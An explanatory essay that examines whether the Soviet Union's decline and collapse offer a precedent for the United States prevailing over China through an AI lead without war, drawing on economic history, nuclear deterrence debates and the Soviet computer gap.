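# The Soviet collapse as a precedent for prevailing over a nuclear rival without war

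## What happened between 1985 and 1991, and the argument built on it

The Soviet Union was a federation of fifteen republics and the largest country in the world. The Communist Party governed the country from its founding in 1922. From the late 1940s it was the main rival of the United States in the Cold War, a contest over arms, allies and ideology in which the two never fought each other directly. By the end of 1991 the Party had lost power and the republics had become separate states. No foreign army attacked the Soviet Union during its collapse, and it still had one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals when it broke up.

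The Soviet Union lost a long rivalry despite having nuclear weapons. This is unusual because a state that attacks a nuclear power risks its own destruction, so it is hard to see how a rival could win. If the Soviet Union lost because it had fallen too far behind, then perhaps a country with a large enough lead over a nuclear rival need only keep the lead and wait. Artificial intelligence (AI) might give the United States such a lead over China. How far the Soviet case supports this argument depends a good deal on which part of the Soviet collapse one means.

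### From reform to dissolution

In March 1985 the Communist Party chose Mikhail Gorbachev, then 54, as its leader. He took over a command economy, in which planners set output, prices and investment. Growth had slowed since the 1970s, and shortages of basic foods were common in parts of the country, as the historian Jeremi Suri notes in *Explaining the End of the Cold War* (2002). Soviet troops had been fighting in Afghanistan since December 1979 to protect Moscow's hold there. Others were stationed in Eastern Europe, where six communist governments belonged to the Warsaw Pact, Moscow's military alliance.

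Gorbachev responded with two programmes meant to repair socialism. Perestroika ("restructuring") loosened the planners' hold on enterprises and later brought contested elections. Glasnost ("openness") relaxed censorship, and Soviet citizens began to argue in public about subjects such as Stalin's crimes. In *Sarah Paine*, a Dwarkesh Podcast lecture on why Russia lost the Cold War, the historian says one of Gorbachev's false assumptions was that history could only move towards communism, never back to capitalism.

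The Soviet retreat abroad came first. In April 1988 Moscow signed accords to leave Afghanistan. That December, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the armed forces by half a million men and pull several tank divisions out of Eastern Europe. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989.

Then the East European regimes fell, nearly all within six months. In Poland, strikes in 1988 pushed the government into talks with Solidarity, the independent trade union it had outlawed. Elections followed on 4 June 1989, and Solidarity won every seat open to it but one. In October some 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, in East Germany. On 9 November a reporter asked an East German official, Günter Schabowski, when new travel rules would take effect. Schabowski did not know and guessed that they applied immediately. Crowds went to the Berlin Wall that evening, and the guards at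 one gate opened it. The regimes in Czechoslovakia and Romania fell before the end of the year. Soviet tanks had put down revolts in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but in 1989 the Soviet garrisons stayed in their barracks.

In 1990 the trouble spread into the Soviet Union itself. In March its parliament, at Gorbachev's urging, removed the Party's guaranteed monopoly of power from the constitution (Article 6). Lithuania declared independence the same month, and over the following months most other republics, including Russia, declared that their own laws overrode Soviet ones. Germany unified in October as a member of NATO. Gorbachev had at first flatly opposed this, but West German money helped to change his mind. By Paine's account on the Dwarkesh Podcast, West Germany paid five billion Deutschmarks when Gorbachev accepted unification and later provided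 fifteen billion more, part of it to build flats for returning soldiers so that they would be busy furnishing their homes instead of plotting a coup.

On 19 August 1991 a group of senior officials, including the heads of the army and the KGB, attempted a coup. They confined Gorbachev to his holiday house and declared emergency rule, but gave up within three days. Boris Yeltsin, whom Russians had elected as their republic's president in June, suspended the Communist Party in Russia and banned it in November. On 1 December Ukrainians voted for independence by more than nine to one. A week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus signed the Belavezha Accords, which declared the Soviet Union at an end. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December.

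Soviet troops killed civilians in Tbilisi in 1989, Baku in 1990 and Vilnius in January 1991, and about a thousand people died in the Romanian revolution. Below, "peaceful" means that the superpowers did not fight each other and that nobody used a nuclear weapon.

### Three outcomes under one name

People often use "the Soviet collapse" to mean three different things together. The first is retrenchment, a deliberate cut in a state's foreign commitments and military effort, which Moscow carried out between 1988 and 1991. The second is regime collapse, in which the ruling party or government loses power but the state may survive. In the Soviet case, this began with the vote on Article 6 and ended with Yeltsin's ban. The third is state dissolution, in which the country itself breaks up into several.

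Any of these can happen without the others. Britain gave up most of its empire after 1945 but kept its constitution. Poland and Hungary changed regimes in 1989 without changing their borders. Czechoslovakia's communists lost power in 1989, but the country split only in January 1993, under elected governments and for separate reasons.

The events of 1985 to 1991 may have no single cause. Paine's lecture surveys rival explanations, several of which answer different questions. The American navy's pursuit of Soviet submarines may help explain why Moscow wanted to end the arms race, but it does little to explain why Ukrainians voted to leave the Soviet Union. The ethnic revolts, of which Paine counts 76 by 1990, bear on the dissolution, but Gorbachev had decided to leave Afghanistan before most of them broke out. Suri also treats the end of the Cold War and the later Soviet disintegration as separate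 steps. He thinks internal difficulties and outside pressure had made some major change almost unavoidable by the early 1980s, but that neither step had to take the form it did. If that is right, the history is better evidence that a declining power will pull back than that it will break up.

The distinction also matters for what an American strategist would count as success. China could retrench by dropping its claim to Taiwan, and the Communist Party might still govern it. Some want the Party gone. Hardly anyone should want the third outcome, the breakup of the state, because in 1991 it left long-range nuclear weapons in four new countries: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The last warheads outside Russia were not moved there until November 1996.

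### The arsenal, and why war was no way to win

The nuclear weapons outlasted the Soviet empire, the Party and the state. Russia still has them, and Goldstein and Salib note in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that it is one of at least two countries able to destroy the planet.

Nuclear weapons were such an effective shield because they provided what strategists call a secure second strike, the ability to survive an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. If a state has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95 per cent of them, the remaining fifty are enough to ruin fifty cities. The number that survive has little to do with whose economy is larger or whose army is better, so even a state that is far stronger in every other respect has no attractive way to win by war. Submarines do the most to protect the surviving warheads because they can stay hidden in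 the ocean for months.

But this kind of security comes in degrees. In the 1980s American submarines began to track Soviet ones in their home waters, and in 1987 the Soviet marshal Sergei Akhromeyev complained to his American hosts that they knew where his submarines were but he did not know where theirs were. Deterrence also has limited reach. Goldstein and Salib point out that America's arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. The side with better conventional forces can expect to win contests of that sort. A strong state can therefore make a nuclear rival give ground abroad, which is a route to retrenchment, even though it cannot threaten the regime at home.

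Whether AI could change this is disputed. The debate is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the work that people can do, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argues in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of a few years in superintelligence would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent, using better sensors to find submarines and swarms of tiny drones to disable launchers. Goldstein and Salib are unsure. Seawater limits how far away a submarine's engine can be usefully heard, however capable the AI analysing the sound, and a threatened state would harden its forces or set them to fire automatically. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists the difficulty of neutralising nuclear weapons among the reasons to doubt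 that even superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage.

The Soviet precedent matters if deterrence holds. If Aschenbrenner is right, the leader could disarm its rival and would not need the precedent.

### The argument in four claims

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks advocates of an AI race what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year or two before China. It could try to cripple Chinese laboratories by hacking, bomb them, share the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth while China catches up. Gwern doubts that the advocates have chosen any of these. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* similarly argues that no government or company has a clear idea of what winning would look like.

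The Soviet case suggests an answer: keep growing, attack nobody, and let the rival give way. As an argument it runs:

1. A gap with the West brought the Soviet Union down.
2. AI could open a gap at least as large between the United States and China.
3. The causes that worked on the Soviet Union would work on China.
4. The process would again stay peaceful.

Therefore a sufficient lead in AI could let the United States prevail over China without disarming or attacking it.

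The first claim is vague. "Gap" might mean relative decline, a loss of economic or military weight compared with rivals that can occur even while a country's own output grows. It might also mean a lag in particular technologies, or the difference between the goods in Soviet and Western shops. "Brought down" could refer to any of the three outcomes, and showing that slow growth led to retrenchment does not establish that it would end a regime.

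The argument also requires all four claims to be true. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be about 24 per cent. They are probably not independent, and each of the last two may make the other less likely. The more clearly a growing gap threatened China's leaders with a Soviet-style collapse, the more reason they would have to use force while they still could. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, call this pressure "temporal claustrophobia", a term from the historian Nick Mulder, and cite Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. They use it to argue that America must never let its lead slip, since brief parity might tempt Beijing to move against Taiwan, but it applies at least as well to a China that is falling steadily behind.

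### Who draws the precedent

The four claims mostly come from different people. Those who cite the Soviet collapse as a model for dealing with China are usually thinking about policy more than AI. For example, Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, and Mike Gallagher, a former congressman, called in 2024 for victory over China, modelled on Ronald Reagan's policy towards Moscow. Paine thinks a second Cold War may be under way, which is why she goes back to the first, but the lesson she draws is to treat allies generously and look beyond the next election.

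Other writers on technology and AI draw different lessons from the Cold War. In *Our Freedom or Their Tyranny*, Shyam Sankar, an executive at the software company Palantir, comes close to the idea of winning by technology alone, but with the United States as the possible loser. He repeats the physicist Edward Teller's 1957 warning that the Soviet Union could conquer America "without fighting", through a growing scientific lead, and applies it to China. Teller's warning is also a reason for caution about such forecasts, since the Soviet Union fell behind instead. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, looks to the late 1950s and early 1960s and concludes that the superpowers need a new détente built on AI arms control. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that deterrence held, even when American weapons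 pulled well ahead, only because no defence could stop a Soviet counterattack. An AI lead that supplied such a defence would remove that safety, the post argues, and Beijing might prefer war to waiting for it.

Most writers who argue that a growth lead, a lasting advantage in the rate of economic growth, could bring dominance cite precedents other than the Soviet collapse, or none. The clearest statement is Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), in which Tom Davidson argues that the leader in AI might come to produce nearly all the world's output without aggression, provided it could stop others from copying its technology. Davidson never mentions the Soviet Union. Sytsma's RAND study, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), models how an early lead in AGI might reinforce itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance, and finds this possible but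 not inevitable. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) uses the Industrial Revolution as its comparison. Prasad and Welch, who expect an AI lead to widen the gap in output and so deter Beijing, cite the Anglo-German naval race and the Second World War. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) makes the more political argument that the winner of the AI race will be able to subvert its adversaries through economic and military growth.

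In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark attributes a strategy called "entente" to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and to RAND. He reports that others privately call it "crush China". Tegmark opposes the strategy, and his description is not evidence that Amodei reasons from the Soviet collapse.

Economic growth alone would not bring victory over a rival. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that AGI would not produce geopolitical dominance by itself, because a state would still have to convert it into wealth, power and influence. Even if the leading state succeeded completely in Davidson's sense and produced 99 per cent of the world's output, its rival could keep its ruling party, borders and missiles. For anything like 1991 to follow, falling behind would have to affect the rival's government, and the case that it would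 do so rests on why the Soviet leadership began to retreat.

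## The view that economic stagnation forced the Soviet retreat

The most straightforward explanation is that Moscow could no longer afford its position in the world. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) make this case in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*. They argue that the cost of that position mattered more than new ideas among Gorbachev and his advisers, which other scholars had credited for the retreat. In their account, decline made the old foreign policy so expensive that even officials who disliked the new one could not offer a workable alternative. Their argument covers the retrenchment but not the breakup of the Soviet Union.

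### How far the Soviet economy fell behind

Apart from the war years, the Soviet economy grew quickly from the 1920s to the 1960s, especially in the 1950s. Growth slowed steadily from 1960, then more sharply in the mid-1970s. Brooks and Wohlforth compare official Soviet statistics, the CIA's estimates and the gloomier calculations of the Russian economist G. I. Khanin. The three differ on how much the country produced, but all show the slowdown. *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2024) puts growth in output per head at 3.4 per cent a year in the 1950s and 0.7 per cent in the 1980s. Its figures show the Soviet Union growing in parallel with the United States until the early 1970s and then falling behind.

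The CIA estimated that Soviet output peaked relative to American output in 1970, at 57 per cent, a figure many economists consider too high. In the ten years before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew on average about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy. Over a decade, a gap of that size reduces relative size only slightly. An economy that starts at 57 per cent of its rival's size and grows one point a year more slowly will be at about 52 per cent after ten years, 45 per cent after twenty-five and 35 per cent after fifty. Its relative size would take about seventy years to halve.

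But gaps of this size have frightened great powers before. Brooks and Wohlforth point to Britain and Germany between 1893 and 1913, when British growth lagged by an average of 0.8 points a year. Over those twenty years Britain's economy grew by 56 per cent and Germany's by 90 per cent, which implies a gap nearer one point and makes the British case even more like the Soviet one. British politicians and industrialists agonised over the lag, and Britain cut back its commitments and sought better relations with its rivals, including Germany. The Soviet leaders faced a harder adjustment. They were used to two generations of rapid growth, and their growth rate halved between 1975 and 1980, a slowdown that took Britain a generation.

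The comparison is decent evidence that a one-point gap can change a country's foreign policy, though not that it can bring down a government.

The raw figures probably understate the Soviet problem. Soviet goods were shoddy and wore out quickly, so more of each year's output went to replacing them, and some of the output counted as growth was useless. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, most economists suspected that a Soviet-type economy growing at 3 per cent a year was actually stagnating. A slowdown that would have been a minor problem in a market economy therefore led to shortages and production backlogs in the Soviet Union.

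### Why Moscow was so sensitive to decline

Britain in 1900 had several rivals and could hope that they would use their gains against one another. The Soviet Union had one main rival, and most of the other large advanced economies sided with that rival. Any share of output Moscow lost went to the opposing camp.

It also mattered that the Soviet Union was the challenger. A leading state can decline for a long time and remain the leader. The American share of output fell for fifteen years after 1945 as other countries recovered from the war, and the United States never had to rethink its role. The Soviet Union had never come close to matching the American economy, so its claim to equal standing depended on the expectation that it would catch up. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that once it started to fall further behind, it eventually had to find a different role.

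In the meantime, the Soviet Union could keep up the contest only by taking more out of a smaller economy. It spent a large share of national output on its military and also had allies to support. It sent Eastern Europe energy and raw materials in return for manufactured goods, most of them worse than it could have bought with the same exports on the world market. The energy became increasingly expensive to extract as the easily reached deposits ran out. After the rise of Solidarity, Moscow also funded large subsidised loans to Poland, East Germany and Bulgaria. Yet East European growth fell from 3.2 per cent a year in the 1970s to 0.9 per cent in the first half of the 1980s. In 1984 Konstantin Chernenko, Gorbachev's predecessor, publicly told the allies to start meeting their economic responsibilities.

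This limits how far the case generalises, because a declining state with several rivals or no dependent allies would face less pressure from the same one-point gap.

### Why growth slowed

Soviet planners relied on extensive growth, which means producing more by adding workers and machines instead of using them better. By 1966, Abram Bergson, a Harvard economist, saw why this would become difficult. The Soviet workforce was growing more slowly than output, so unless productivity improved, the stock of capital (buildings and equipment) had to grow faster than output. Capital could keep growing faster only if investment took an ever larger share of output, which would leave less for consumers and the army. Investment's share rose from about 23 per cent in the late 1950s to 27 per cent by 1969, but growth still slowed.

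Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for investment and education. Japan and South Korea had accumulated capital to much the same degree without the same harm to growth. Easterly and Fischer attributed this difference to the Soviet economy's low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

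The elasticity measures how easily machines can replace workers. It is the percentage change in capital per worker that goes with a 1 per cent change in the ratio of labour's marginal product to capital's. A marginal product is the output added by one more unit of labour or capital. If the elasticity is close to zero, every machine needs its own operator, so a factory gains nothing by buying more machines than it has operators. If it is high, the machines can do the operators' work.

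Suppose an economy has a fixed number of workers, and its capital and output both start at 1. Output follows the standard formula Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where K is capital, L is labour and the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ). At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes Y = √(KL). The table shows how output changes as capital doubles three times.

| Capital | Output if elasticity is 1 | Output if elasticity is 0.75 | Output if elasticity is 0.4 |
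|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.85 | 1.47 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 2.37 | 1.54 |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1, each doubling of capital adds 41 per cent to output. If it is 0.4, the first doubling adds 30 per cent, the second 13 per cent and the third only 5 per cent. In that case, no amount of capital could raise output above 1.59 times its starting level.

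Saul's (2017) *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?* reports that Easterly and Fischer estimated the Soviet Union's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.37. With a figure that low, they could attribute the whole slowdown to the falling return on new capital. Total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that added labour and capital do not explain, had been constant throughout.

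That estimate has not held up well. *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* (Beare 2008) found an error in it: the model let the level of technology jump at the start of each decade, when only its rate of growth should have changed. By Saul's account, correcting this raises the elasticity to 0.75, with much larger margins of error. At 0.75, even the third doubling in the table still adds 28 per cent. Productivity growth in the corrected model falls from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1950s to slightly below zero in the 1980s. *Reply to Brendan Beare* (Easterly and Fischer 2008) accepted the criticism but again found a low elasticity with a modified model. Saul notes that productivity growth declines strongly in that version too. *Capital-Labour Substitution and Slowdown in Soviet Economic Growth* (Bairam 1990) had separately estimated an elasticity below one and falling. Probably extra capital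 added less and less output, and the economy also became worse at finding better ways to use it.

Military spending seems to have slowed Soviet growth less than people often assume. Easterly and Fischer called the evidence that it contributed to the decline "tentative" in an early version of their study, and described its contribution as modest in the published version. CIA analysts had reached a similar view by 1970, because the Soviet economy had grown fastest in the 1950s, when the military took a larger share of output.

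On any of these accounts, the trouble started inside the Soviet economy, and the gap with America opened mainly because Soviet growth fell. A lead in AI would instead open a gap by raising American growth. A rival whose economy kept growing at its old rate would avoid the shortages that made relative decline so painful for Moscow.

### What the CIA and the Politburo knew

After the collapse, many people said that American intelligence had missed the stagnation. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan claimed that the CIA had thought the Soviet economy was about three times its real size and had kept reporting that it was soaring. The historian Marc Trachtenberg checked such claims against the record in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018). He found that the agency did expect the Soviet Union to catch up quickly in the late 1950s, but soon changed its mind. In January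 1964 it announced that Soviet growth had dropped below 2.5 per cent in the previous two years. By 1966 its leading expert on the Soviet economy was calling the slowdown "a well-known story". A 1977 CIA study forecast growth of 2 to 3.5 per cent a year in the 1980s, and in 1979 the agency's director told Congress that the squeeze on resources might become severe enough to force a change.

Economists still dispute the size of the Soviet economy, since any total depends on many assumptions about what the goods were worth. In 1984 the CIA estimated that Soviet output had fallen from 58 per cent of the American level in 1975 to 55 per cent by the early 1980s. Angus Maddison, an authority on historical national accounts, thought the agency's growth figures were the best available but put the 1975 peak at about 45 per cent. Moynihan's charge would imply a figure nearer 20 per cent. Trachtenberg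 considers the evidence for such low figures weak, partly because an economy that small could not have built the Soviet armed forces. The stagnation argument depends more on the trend than on the level, and Maddison and the CIA agree that the Soviet Union was losing ground after the mid-1970s.

Soviet leaders also knew the economy was in trouble. In 1965 the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, said in a speech that productivity growth had slowed and that enterprises had too little freedom. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Party from 1964 to 1982, discussed the economy's problems with the Party's Central Committee in 1972 and again in 1973. Anatoly Chernyaev, a Party official who later advised Gorbachev, described the reaction to the 1972 speech in his diary. A prominent figure in Soviet industry remarked in a crowd of committee members that the speeches kept getting nicer while things got worse,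 and nobody turned round.

This evidence is a problem for Brooks and Wohlforth, who argue that perceptions followed the real decline quite closely. They cite minutes from the early 1980s in which members of the Politburo, the Party's top committee, worry about the country's weakening position. But if the leadership understood the basic problem by 1965, it lived with that knowledge for about twenty years, so knowing that one is falling behind is evidently not enough to cause a retreat.

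At first, even Gorbachev planned to increase military spending for 1986–90, tried to end the war in Afghanistan by escalating it, and agreed to send more arms to Soviet clients in the Third World. Brooks and Wohlforth interpret these decisions as a sign that he expected faster growth to pay for them. By 1988 it was clear that growth would not, and the large unilateral cuts began.

### Oil, grain and hard currency

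Oil helps explain why the leadership could wait so long. The West Siberian fields were expanding when the world price quadrupled in 1973–74, and the price rose steeply again after the Iranian revolution of 1979. By the early 1980s, oil and gas exports earned more than half of the Soviet Union's hard currency, the dollars and other money that foreign sellers would accept.

In *Collapse of an Empire* (2007), Yegor Gaidar, the economist who ran Russia's government for much of 1992, centred his account of the collapse on the Soviet Union's use of oil money to buy grain. He argued that Soviet agriculture never recovered from Stalin's forced collectivisation and could not feed the growing cities. Grain imports rose from about 2 million tonnes in 1970 to about 46 million in 1984. The sellers wanted hard currency, so the Soviet food supply came to depend on the price of oil. In September 1985 Saudi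 Arabia announced that it would stop limiting its output to support that price. Oil fell from about $30 a barrel late that year to near $10 in the summer of 1986, which Gaidar estimated cost the Soviet Union some $20 billion a year.

Gaidar thought Moscow could have adjusted by importing less food, by making its East European allies pay hard currency for their oil, or by cutting the military and its industries. Any of these would have angered people whose support the leadership needed, so it borrowed instead. By 1989 Western banks no longer wanted to lend, and only Western governments could lend enough. Gaidar argued that a leadership asking those governments for credit could not sustain a crackdown in Eastern Europe or the Baltic republics.

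The 1986 crash in oil prices is a more specific explanation than slow growth, and it better explains why the retreat came in the late 1980s. But the payments figures that Brooks and Wohlforth reproduce fit it only loosely. They show a small hard-currency surplus in 1986 and a deficit of $3.7 billion in 1989. A much larger deficit, $11.8 billion in six months, came in 1990, after the government had lost control of its budget. Cheap oil left Moscow poorer and more dependent on lenders, but it does not seem to have caused an immediate emergency.

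Some admirers of Ronald Reagan credit Washington with the fall in the oil price. Peter Schweizer argued in *Victory* (1994) that William Casey, Reagan's CIA director, pressed the Saudis to raise output to deprive Moscow of dollars. Casey did cultivate the Saudi leadership, and American officials understood that cheap oil would hurt the Soviet Union. But the Saudis had strong reasons of their own to raise output. To prop up the price, they had cut production from about 10 million barrels a day at the start of the decade to between 2 and 3 million in the summer of 1985. Meanwhile, North Sea producers pumped more, other OPEC members exceeded their quotas, and consumers used less, so the Saudis were losing both revenue and customers. In April 1986 Vice-President George Bush travelled to Riyadh and voiced concern that the price had fallen too far, because it was ruining American oil producers.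 He would probably not have done so if Washington had planned the crash. More likely, Washington benefited from a Saudi decision that it had not brought about.

A fall in the oil price is also different from falling behind a rival economically, because it can hurt any country that pays for imported food with oil exports, however fast its rival is growing.

### Pressure to change, but not collapse

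Slow growth explains why Soviet leaders wanted change much better than it explains why their state disappeared. According to Zhuravskaya and colleagues, Soviet income per head peaked in 1989, the year Eastern Europe broke away. Output grew slightly that year and did not shrink until 1990, so most of the economic collapse came after political control had started to fail. Robert English, a specialist on the period whom Trachtenberg cites, argues that until the late 1980s the Politburo faced nothing like the pressure a democratic government would have felt in a similar position. It could believe that the system was stable and that retreat was only one of its options. Trachtenberg, who takes Soviet economic troubles very seriously, adds that China's experience shows how differently things might have gone.

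Brooks and Wohlforth can accept most of this, since they set out to explain only retrenchment. Their best evidence on that question comes from men who hated the outcome. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who joined the August 1991 coup, later said that the Soviet Union had needed to get out of the Cold War because it lacked the strength to oppose America and its allies. Marshal Akhromeyev, who hanged himself when the coup failed, had written with a former deputy foreign minister that the country could not afford to continue the military confrontation after 1985. Both men had a motive to claim instead that Gorbachev had thrown away a winning position. Gorbachev's rivals on economic policy also wanted to spend less on the empire. Conservatives hoped to improve planning and liberals wanted to introduce markets quickly, but both programmes would have cut the empire's costs even more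 than he did.

The collapse probably grew out of the reforms, and without stagnation there would probably have been no reforms. A defender of the stagnation view could point to this, but it makes stagnation only one condition among several, and the Party had stayed firmly in power through years of stagnation.

Decline does not fully explain the form of the retreat either. In the 1950s Moscow responded to America's lead in thermonuclear weapons and missiles by concentrating its resources on catching up, and in the early 1980s senior Soviet officers wanted to do the same for microelectronics. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that relative decline alone cannot explain why Gorbachev instead decided to open the economy to the West. They argue that he did so because new technology had become too costly and complex for a country to develop in isolation.

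## The view that technological lag made the contest unwinnable

The computer was the main technology that had become too costly to develop alone. During the 1970s and 1980s, cheap microchips spread through the offices, factories and weapons of North America, Western Europe and Japan, but hardly reached those of the Soviet bloc. Economists call the computer a general-purpose technology because, like electricity, it has uses in almost every industry. AI is probably another, so the computer gap is the part of Soviet history that most resembles an American lead in AI over China. On this view, the Soviet Union could not hope to recover the way a country whose growth had merely slowed could, because without computers it would fall behind in every industry that used them, including arms.

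### The computer gap

In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States made 8,668,000, according to figures that Brooks and Wohlforth cite. That was about 170 times as many, at a time when the CIA thought the American economy was only about twice the size of the Soviet economy.

The comparison probably exaggerates Soviet weakness. People can use a personal computer and printer to publish, and the authorities kept even photocopiers locked up, so the low figure partly reflects what they were willing to let people use. Soviet engineers had built respectable computers in the 1950s and 1960s, and the armed forces had first claim on the electronics industry's output. Still, Soviet research was getting worse results for more money. It absorbed a growing share of national income in the early 1980s, yet the number of patents Soviet scientists obtained abroad fell by almost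 11 per cent between 1981 and 1985. Gorbachev later wrote that the military took 20 of the 25 billion roubles the country spent on science.

Soviet officers noticed the problem early. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977 to 1984, told the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* in May 1984 that new conventional weapons were approaching nuclear ones in effectiveness. He meant weapons that combined sensors, computers and guided missiles. An aircraft could detect a column of tanks far behind the front, and missiles could destroy it before it arrived. This was a serious threat to an army that planned to win in Europe by sending forward successive waves of armour.

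Ogarkov went further in private. The American journalist Leslie Gelb reported in 1992 that Ogarkov had told him nine years earlier that modern military power depended on computers, which small children played with in America but many offices in the Soviet defence ministry lacked. Ogarkov thought the Soviet Union could not catch up without an economic revolution, and wondered whether it could have one without a political revolution. Gelb published this only after the collapse had made it look prophetic, so Ogarkov's 1984 interview is firmer evidence, though narrower in scope.

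Other officers were alarmed too. Many Soviet policymakers still trusted the weapons they had, but worried about the next generation and how quickly it was coming. General Makhmut Gareev, a former deputy chief of the General Staff, later described a plan for a crash programme in microelectronics, similar to the earlier Soviet effort that had put all the country's resources into nuclear weapons. He and his colleagues wanted to merge research institutes, set up new laboratories and bring in the best scientists.

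Brooks and Wohlforth think a microelectronics programme would have been much harder for the Soviet Union to afford than the earlier bomb and missile programmes. Those had drawn on the rapid growth of the 1950s, but the economy was now barely growing. Money may not have been the main obstacle, however. A bomb programme has one customer, and a test shows whether the product works. Chips improve because thousands of different customers find uses for them and demand better ones, and the military could not create those customers by command.

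### Why planning worked for rockets and failed for computers

In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that Soviet industry struggled with computers because central direction suits a country catching up with existing technology but fails once the country reaches the frontier.

A country that is catching up can see what it needs. If its rivals make steel in a certain kind of mill, planners can order the same mill, send engineers and capital to build it, and judge the managers by the tonnes they produce. They can do this quickly because they need nobody's agreement. At the technological frontier, nobody knows which designs will work or what people will want to do with them. The relevant knowledge is scattered among engineers and users, a problem the economist Friedrich Hayek raised against planning in general. Finding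 out requires many people to try different things, most of which will fail. A hierarchy is bad at this because each proposal needs the approval of the same few superiors, who have little reason to back a project that will probably embarrass them.

Frey contrasts Zelenograd, the centrally run microelectronics city outside Moscow, with Silicon Valley. An engineer in California whose employer rejected an idea could take it to a competitor or start a company, while an engineer in Zelenograd could only take it to another institute under the same ministry.

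The argument also applies to economies that were not communist. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones, and Japanese companies spent about two-thirds of their research effort on better processes. Those companies did less well when the important innovations moved into software. Frey says that planning in France and state-owned companies in Italy also worked well during the postwar recovery but less well later. These cases make it more plausible that coordination itself was the problem. They also count against the idea that technological lag is enough to cause collapse, since Japan missed much of the software boom and remained a stable democracy.

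Frey's distinction between catching up and the frontier does not quite fit the Soviet record. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, and sent the first human, Yuri Gagarin, into space with no earlier example to copy. Like the steel mill, these projects had a goal that officials could state in advance, and they could tell whether a rocket had reached orbit. Nobody in 1965 could have written a similar specification for the personal computer.

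The American chip industry also began with government orders, as the Pentagon and NASA bought most of the earliest integrated circuits. But Washington did not decide which companies could exist, and Frey argues that its antitrust cases against IBM and AT&T opened markets to new ones. If this is right, an AI race should favour central direction where the goal is clear, such as building data centres, and competition where people are still discovering what the technology is for.

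### Copying the West

In the late 1960s the Soviet government and its allies chose to copy IBM's System/360, then the leading family of large computers. They had good reason to, because the machines in the family could all run the same programs, and a compatible Soviet computer could use the huge stock of software already written for them.

Soviet copies of American computers always came late. IBM announced the System/360 in 1964, and the first Soviet versions, known as Ryad, appeared in 1972. By then IBM had been selling the System/360's successor for over a year. If computer performance doubles every two years, a follower eight years behind has machines one-sixteenth as good, and the ratio will be the same a decade later if it copies at the same speed. Copying can therefore stop a gap from widening but not close it. Even keeping pace was hard, because engineers can work out a chip's layout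 by examining it but cannot learn that way how to manufacture it in quantity with few defects. The Ryad programme also drew money and people away from Soviet designs that might have developed differently.

*Cold War Computer Arms Race*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, describes the Soviet approach as buying and stealing computer technology instead of creating it. A branch of the KGB called Directorate T did much of the stealing. One of its officers, Vladimir Vetrov, passed several thousand pages of documents to French intelligence in the early 1980s. The Americans then fed misleading data into the Soviet collection system, and Moscow began to distrust what its own spies brought home. NATO countries began breaking up the network in 1983. A country that depends on a rival's designs gives the rival a chance to interfere in this way.

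### What the embargo did

Moscow stole technology partly because it could not buy it. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which kept lists of goods that members agreed not to sell to communist countries. The lists included advanced computers and the equipment to make them. Each member enforced the controls itself, and some goods got through. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers suited to making quieter submarine propellers, one of the Soviet navy's greatest needs.

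It is hard to say how much of the computer gap was due to CoCom. The controls must have raised the price of Western technology and delayed its arrival. But they were nearly as old as the Cold War, so they alone cannot explain why the lag became so much more serious in the 1980s. Ending the embargo would not have been enough to close the gap, because the Soviet Union got poor results from much of the technology it did obtain. Brooks and Wohlforth report that by the late 1980s Soviet policymakers had concluded that simply buying or stealing technology had failed, and that they needed foreign companies to work inside the country.

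The embargo's effect on diplomacy is better documented. Soviet officials understood that the West would relax its controls only if their foreign policy became less threatening, so the embargo gave them an economic reason to pull back. George Shultz recalled Marshal Akhromeyev telling him at the Washington summit in December 1987 that the Soviet Union wanted to join the modern world and could not continue to be isolated. Akhromeyev gave this as a reason for accepting what he called a lopsided arms treaty. *Cold War Computer Arms Race* presents the whole campaign, including the embargo, as a model for deterring China and Russia today. But an embargo creates this incentive only if the target believes that better behaviour would get it lifted.

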